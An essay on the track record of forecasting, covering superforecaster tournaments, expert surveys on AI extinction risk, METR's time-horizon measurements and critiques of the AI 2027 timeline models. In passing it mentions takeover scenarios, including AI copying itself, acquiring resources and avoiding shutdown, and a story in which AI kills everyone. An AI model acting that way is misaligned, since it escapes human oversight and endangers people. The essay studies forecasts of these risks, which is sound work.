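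The researchers randomly assigned most volunteers to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Others received scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more.

Working together helped too. In the first year, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in online teams. Seeing the distribution, which resembles the feedback in a Delphi study, improved accuracy, and teams did better still. RAND had feared the effects of open discussion, but these teams had also received training in how to criticise one another usefully.

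After the first year the researchers put the top 2 per cent, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. Their results did not slip back towards the average, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky. The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves the project's figures to give the usual score for yes-or-no questions.

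| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Some of this accuracy came from working in elite teams, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of teamwork from individual talent because no superforecasters worked alone. The volunteers were also unusual. All had a degree, 83 per cent were men, and they had chosen to spend their spare time on forecasting.

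Governments have not consistently used scored forecasting, despite its success. American intelligence agencies closed their internal prediction market in 2020, the same year Britain's government started a forecasting platform for officials.

### Forecasts over decades

Most of the competition's questions looked a year ahead or less. Longer forecasts are much harder to score, partly because past forecasters seldom gave probabilities. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a study on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving, includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was about 4 per cent too high. Because the forecast gave no range, nobody can tell whether the forecasters would have considered that a success.

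Tetlock had asked a few people for longer-range forecasts. Thirteen answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for border changes. The last of these forecasts could not be checked until 2022.

| Brier scores | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
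| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the rate at which such events turned out to happen. This is a fairly tough comparison, since nobody knew those rates in advance. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases that happened and 9 per cent to those that did not. On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else, and everybody's accuracy fell faster with time than it did on nuclear weapons.

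These results show that some 25-year forecasts can contain real information, but they are far from showing that long-range forecasting works in general. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The specialists spent about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts might do better, and much of the specialists' success could have come from a few well-known facts about South Asia and North Korea.

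### Events with few or no precedents

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next ten years. The specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5 per cent, and the others gave 13 per cent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. A single attack would have reversed the ranking, although one outcome is almost no evidence of the true risk.

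The estimates for longer periods at least show whether people's answers were consistent. If the chance of an event is *p* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The specialists' estimate of 5 per cent for a decade therefore implies about 40 per cent for a century, which was their average answer. The others' estimate of 13 per cent implies about 75 per cent, but they answered 42 per cent. The specialists were more consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

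When the probabilities are tiny, even a large number of questions may not show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance each, another gives them 0.1 per cent, and the first is right. There is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. That discourages carelessness about disasters, but there are still too few disasters to test the forecasts against. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, faced the same difficulty when they held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival.

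### What futurology could have copied

Climate modellers and tournament organisers both gave many people or models the same task and compared the results with a simple alternative, such as no change or the base rate. This method doesn't require physical laws or quick answers. RAND could have asked a second panel the questions it put to its experts in 1964, and Kahn and Wiener could have done the same with their list of innovations.

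Futurists could also have checked their forecasts repeatedly. Robert Ament and a few others looked back at Delphi forecasts, but this never became routine. Organisers could have included questions about the next year or two in every long-range questionnaire. Poor results on those would have been an early warning of overconfidence, though good results would not have shown that the panel could forecast accurately fifty years ahead.

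Climate science's most useful separation, between physics and human behaviour, is harder for other fields to copy. Carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whatever people believe about it, so modellers can calculate the response to a given level of emissions without predicting politics. Forecasts of unemployment or war depend on human behaviour throughout, and people may change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. Emissions scenarios have this problem too, so the long record of accurate warming projections is no evidence that anyone can predict coal use in 2080.

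Forecasting tournaments depend on questions that resolve quickly. Researchers used 199 questions that closed after about three months on average, so they could identify the best forecasters in one year and test them again in the next. Someone who makes only fifty-year forecasts will never get that feedback. Futurists with short-range skill could have demonstrated it, then argued that some of it carried over to longer periods. They would still have had to admit, as Tetlock and colleagues do, that the evidence for this carryover was thin.

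## AI risk: expert surveys and estimates of catastrophe

Researchers have mostly used expert elicitation to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, although nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. They have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and they have paid experts and superforecasters to debate one another. Since 2025 they have also surveyed one large panel every month.

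### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the last and largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied.

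Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which reached 50 per cent in 2047. The date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys.

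Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their averaged forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116, although machines that can do every task could presumably do every job. Forecasts also varied with the form of the answer. On the question about tasks, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50 per cent date 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

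The survey also had three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the question about losing control received higher estimates. Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the researchers assigned the questions at random, and chance would not easily produce so large a gap in the means. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, as detail does in a scenario.

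The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Respondents also forecast when AI would manage 39 narrower tasks, and those dates are easier to check. For example, their averaged forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years (by about 2050).

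### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general.

The organisers knew that a forecasting tournament was poorly suited to existential risk. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcomes are hard to find. The tournament therefore also rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants first answered privately, then debated in online teams and revised their answers.

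| Median estimate by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |

Before the debate, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 6 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. After it, the gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thought the news might explain some of the change. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he recalled that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied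 that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because forecasts for 2100 were unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

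In April and May 2023 the institute brought together two groups of 11 people who disagreed sharply about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

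Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world's annual output below $1 trillion for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that governments and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

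Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. A consistent forecaster cannot expect these answers to lower their estimate on average. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring event by 2030. If the event would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent, its absence must raise it to 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Two people who disagree can still expect their estimates to move closer together, and the researchers used this expected convergence to measure how useful each crux was.

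One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this very unlikely, but said such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

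Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

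The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Because the question included outcomes milder than extinction, the similar figures do not mean the groups nearly agreed about extinction. They do suggest that many sceptics took the danger seriously but expected it to arrive later.

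### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong?* lists the probabilities participants gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
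| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

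*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same error in an earlier contest, held from 2021 to 2023, in which AI beat most forecasts on tests such as MATH. By the second year machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters were still guessing too low. They probably erred because they were in the habit of expecting little change, which works well for forecasting borders and governments but not for a technology that is improving quickly.

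Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies, though. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

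The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk. Short-term errors are therefore little reason to trust the experts' 3 per cent for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Someone can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone. Such underestimates are a better reason to distrust forecasts that powerful AI will arrive late. Whether they also justify a higher probability of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous fast progress is than slow progress.

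### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has addressed that question. It started in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

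Experts and superforecasters now give similar AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median forecast in both groups was an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. It counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

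Those dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If it does arrive this century, the experts give a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance that it comes by 2065. Including the chance that it does not arrive lowers those figures to 40 and 60 per cent. An even chance is midway between the two, so the experts' even-chance date is roughly 2057.

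Superforecasters have also revised their views faster than the experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they raised their rating of AI's likely importance in 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. Their forecasts may still be too low. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

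The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel made these estimates in May and June 2026 under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. AI would still be only a capable assistant if progress was slow, but would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks if it was rapid.

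| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If forecasters are still underestimating AI, the higher row deserves more weight, and the estimated risk by 2100 could be up to five times as large. Panellists argued that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Even the higher figure is below the 12 per cent that experts gave in 2022 without assuming a particular speed of progress. But the 2026 panel contains different people, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

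The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, which would be much easier to check. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent.

The Delphi method is also in use again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it to question 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, but these estimates are still hard to reconcile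 with the other panel's 62 per cent chance by 2050 of an event that might kill 50 people. Perhaps the Delphi experts counted different kinds of harm as catastrophic, or perhaps considering the risks one at a time made each seem more likely.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates of extinction. They accept that probabilities for unique events can make sense in principle. But they argue that a government must be able to justify its reasons for restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify these estimates to a reasonable person who doubts them.

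Insurers estimate risk from past cases, which statisticians call a reference class, but there are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. They can also estimate how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

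That leaves personal judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. A forecaster's record on other questions is little help in choosing between these estimates because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, ordinary scoring can hardly detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same answers but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

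This calculation depends heavily on the mix of questions. An organiser could ask only about independent events with a true probability of one in a million. If the second forecaster's estimate of 1 per cent for each were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 such events happened. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the exaggeration, but they could not establish that someone who judges dam failures well can also judge AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger objection.

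Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often become AI researchers in the belief that the technology will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI should bear the burden of proof.

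### What happens if nobody gives a number?

Karger's main reply, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, is that policymakers have to make decisions even if they refuse to estimate the risk, and those decisions rely on forecasts. A legislator who rejects a safety rule because the danger is speculative has judged the risk to be small, just as one who supports the rule has judged it to be large. If they state their estimates, other people can at least see where they disagree.

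A reader of the essay raised a related problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. This is also a judgement about an event with no precedent, and they had not yet argued for it. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk were high.

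These replies show that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, but a panel's median may still be a poor reason for a costly law. Karger partly agrees, since he thinks officials can act more easily on an analyst's account of how something might happen than on an unexplained number.

The estimates may be most useful for showing whether a decision depends on them. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent is right, but by only 0.012 points if the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is right. If a government would accept the rule's cost for a reduction of 0.01 points, it should adopt the rule whichever group is right. If the rule cost ten times as much, the decision would depend on which group is right, and the government should admit that it does not know.

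Another reader pointed out that a low estimate may already assume that people will take precautions. An asteroid is less likely to destroy civilisation if engineers would deflect it, but that lower probability is not a reason to cancel the deflection. Anyone who uses a forecast of AI catastrophe to argue for or against a policy needs to know whether the forecasters assumed the policy would exist.

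### How the 1974 objections to Delphi apply now

Sackman complained that Delphi organisers seldom defined "expert" in a way others could apply. AI Impacts chose people by where they had published, and the institute uses only superforecasters with a scored record, so another researcher could repeat either selection. No one could repeat the selection of the 2023 concerned group, because its members came through personal recommendations.

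His evidence that experts and laypeople often gave the same answers is harder to deal with. The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. On the questions with known answers, the public did far worse than either group. Expertise helps with short-range forecasts, but nobody has shown that it helps with forecasts of extinction.

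Researchers now measure the effects of wording by giving random groups different versions of a question, which RAND did not do in 1964. After the same members of the public saw a list of rare events, such as death by lightning, with the probability of each, their median estimate fell from 2 per cent to one in 30 million. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left. Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, but as of 2024 the institute had not tested them.

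Reporting mistakes can also make survey results misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented panellists' predictions of how the panel would later vote on three scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ, since someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

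Sampling has improved but remains a weakness. Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. The invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team also compared the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents. That comparison cannot rule out a difference in their opinions about AI.

The tournament's sample was less representative. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The bias could be in either direction. Karger said that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks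 to take part, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real.

Sackman worried about pressure to agree, but it had little visible effect in the tournament or the 2023 project, where people argued for weeks and mostly kept their views. One tournament participant thought strong team identities had made people more stubborn. Some pressure remains, because rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts gives them a reason to stay near the expected median. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that published medians can become the starting point for the next study. In 2023, both groups said they would learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds.

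The institute has now checked forecasts on 38 questions against outcomes and published the errors, which is far better than most Delphi organisers managed. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The answers will show which group better judged the speed of AI progress over eight years, but the estimates of extinction will remain unchecked.

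## AI risk: timeline models and scenarios

Surveys record when experts expect powerful AI. A timeline model instead calculates a date, usually from estimates of how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and how capable it would have to be to reach some milestone. Someone who disagrees with the date can say which estimate they think is wrong.

The best-known early model is a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. At the time, AI systems could do only tasks that take a programmer a few seconds. Using the human brain as a reference point, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford that much. One of the report's "biological anchors" was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10²⁴ operations if it performs 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds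 (about 32 years). Another was the computation in all the nervous systems that existed while humans were evolving, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra weighted the biological anchors by judgement and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, then moved the date to about 2040 two years later. The forecast improved on a bare opinion because critics could dispute its assumptions about hardware prices, budgets and algorithms separately. But the anchors' compute estimates differed by a factor of up to 10¹⁷, and nobody could test which anchor was relevant to training an AI.

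### How METR measures a time horizon

By 2025 AI systems could do enough useful work for researchers to measure it directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR gave people and AI systems the same 170 tasks. People took three seconds to say which of four files was a shell script, and eight hours to speed up a program for testing share trades.

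Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They had to estimate the times for 21 tasks. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. The 80 per cent horizon in this example is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizons of real systems were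 four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and an AI usually finishes them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

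### From a trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It had doubled about every seven months. If the doubling time *d* stays the same, the horizon after *t* months is:

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)*

*H₀* is the starting horizon. The time until the horizon reaches a target *H* is then *t = d × log₂(H/H₀)*, the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. The table starts from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025.

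| Target | Doublings needed | Date if *d* is 7 months | Date if *d* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 6.5 | February 2029 | June 2027 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 10.1 | March 2031 | August 2028 |

A three-month difference in the doubling time moves the nearer date by 20 months and the further one by 30. An error in the starting value matters less. If o3's true horizon was half the measured one, each date moves later by one doubling, which is four or seven months depending on the doubling time.

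Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for the one-month horizon. They noticed that progress seemed faster in 2024 and early 2025, and that at that rate the date could fall in 2027 or even late 2026. But they had only seven leading models from that period, so they put little confidence in the faster trend.

The faster trend has been the better guide so far. The formula gives a horizon of about 12 hours in November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, and about 49 hours with a four-month doubling time. That month METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

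Forecasters who knew the data well were also too cautious. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at ten times a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to shift computing power towards reinforcement learning. Ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, and there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

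### Objections to the time horizon

The newest measurements are the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tests had too few tasks that the latest models failed. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, progress from the lower figure to the upper would take more than a year. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them.

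Critics have also asked whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails some tasks that people find quick, such as simple spatial puzzles, and quickly finishes others that would take a person extremely long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI could therefore progress quickly from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks without its abilities improving any faster than before.

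The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. These adjustments never changed the doubling time by more than a tenth. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but this would move a forecast date by only about five months at the current pace.

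The most serious objection is that the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the people METR timed were new to the projects. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore replace much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. The November update included some tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

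The trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-specified software work, but much weaker evidence about when AI could take over research, because nobody knows what horizon that would require.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The writer Scott Alexander turned the group's work into a month-by-month scenario. In the story, AI takes over programming and then research at a leading American company in 2027, and becomes far more capable than people within the year. The AI then either kills everyone or leaves humanity alive, depending on what the government does. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and the group gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

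Five research supplements accompanied the story. One of them forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming in AI research 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, its main forecasters, used two methods.

Their simpler method extrapolated METR's 80 per cent horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025, to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put that level at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years. They gave about a 40 per cent chance that the horizon's doubling time would stay constant and another 40 per cent that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. They then shortened the estimated time further because they expected AI to help speed up its own development.

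Their preferred method started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. It followed the time horizon trend for a while, then added estimates for other obstacles, such as handling larger and messier projects. They ran thousands of simulations, each drawing the uncertain numbers from a range, to produce a spread of dates.

### The curve that reaches infinity

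The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed that the superexponential curve had a strange property. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

*4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months*

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of where it starts, even if AI can at first handle only tasks that take a few nanoseconds.

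This property also hid how much the two forecasters disagreed. Lifland's ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would reach Lifland's level 28 months after Jurkovic's. On the superexponential curve, the gap would be only about 8 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic had given several reasons for expecting such growth. One was that someone who can manage a one-week project needs few new skills to manage a one-year project. This is plausible for people, but titotal doubted that it held for AI, which has many more examples of short projects than of long ones to learn from. Even if it is true, it does not imply that each doubling takes exactly 10 per cent less time than the last.

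Later measurements have not settled which curve is right. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised the 80 per cent horizon to 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 3.6 doublings in 14 or 15 months. A constant doubling time of four months fits this well, but the superexponential curve also fits, with the same increase taking just over 14 months. By November 2028 the constant rate gives a horizon of about 600 hours, while the superexponential curve has reached infinity.

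titotal made the same point with a different pair of curves. Each had three adjustable numbers and fitted METR's data almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Six stories about the future that fitted the 11 data points, if one accepted their reasons for ignoring some of them, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

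### Other faults in the model

titotal also ran the model backwards, a hindcast that its makers had not tried. The part about AI speeding up research implied that progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had added only 3 to 30 per cent.

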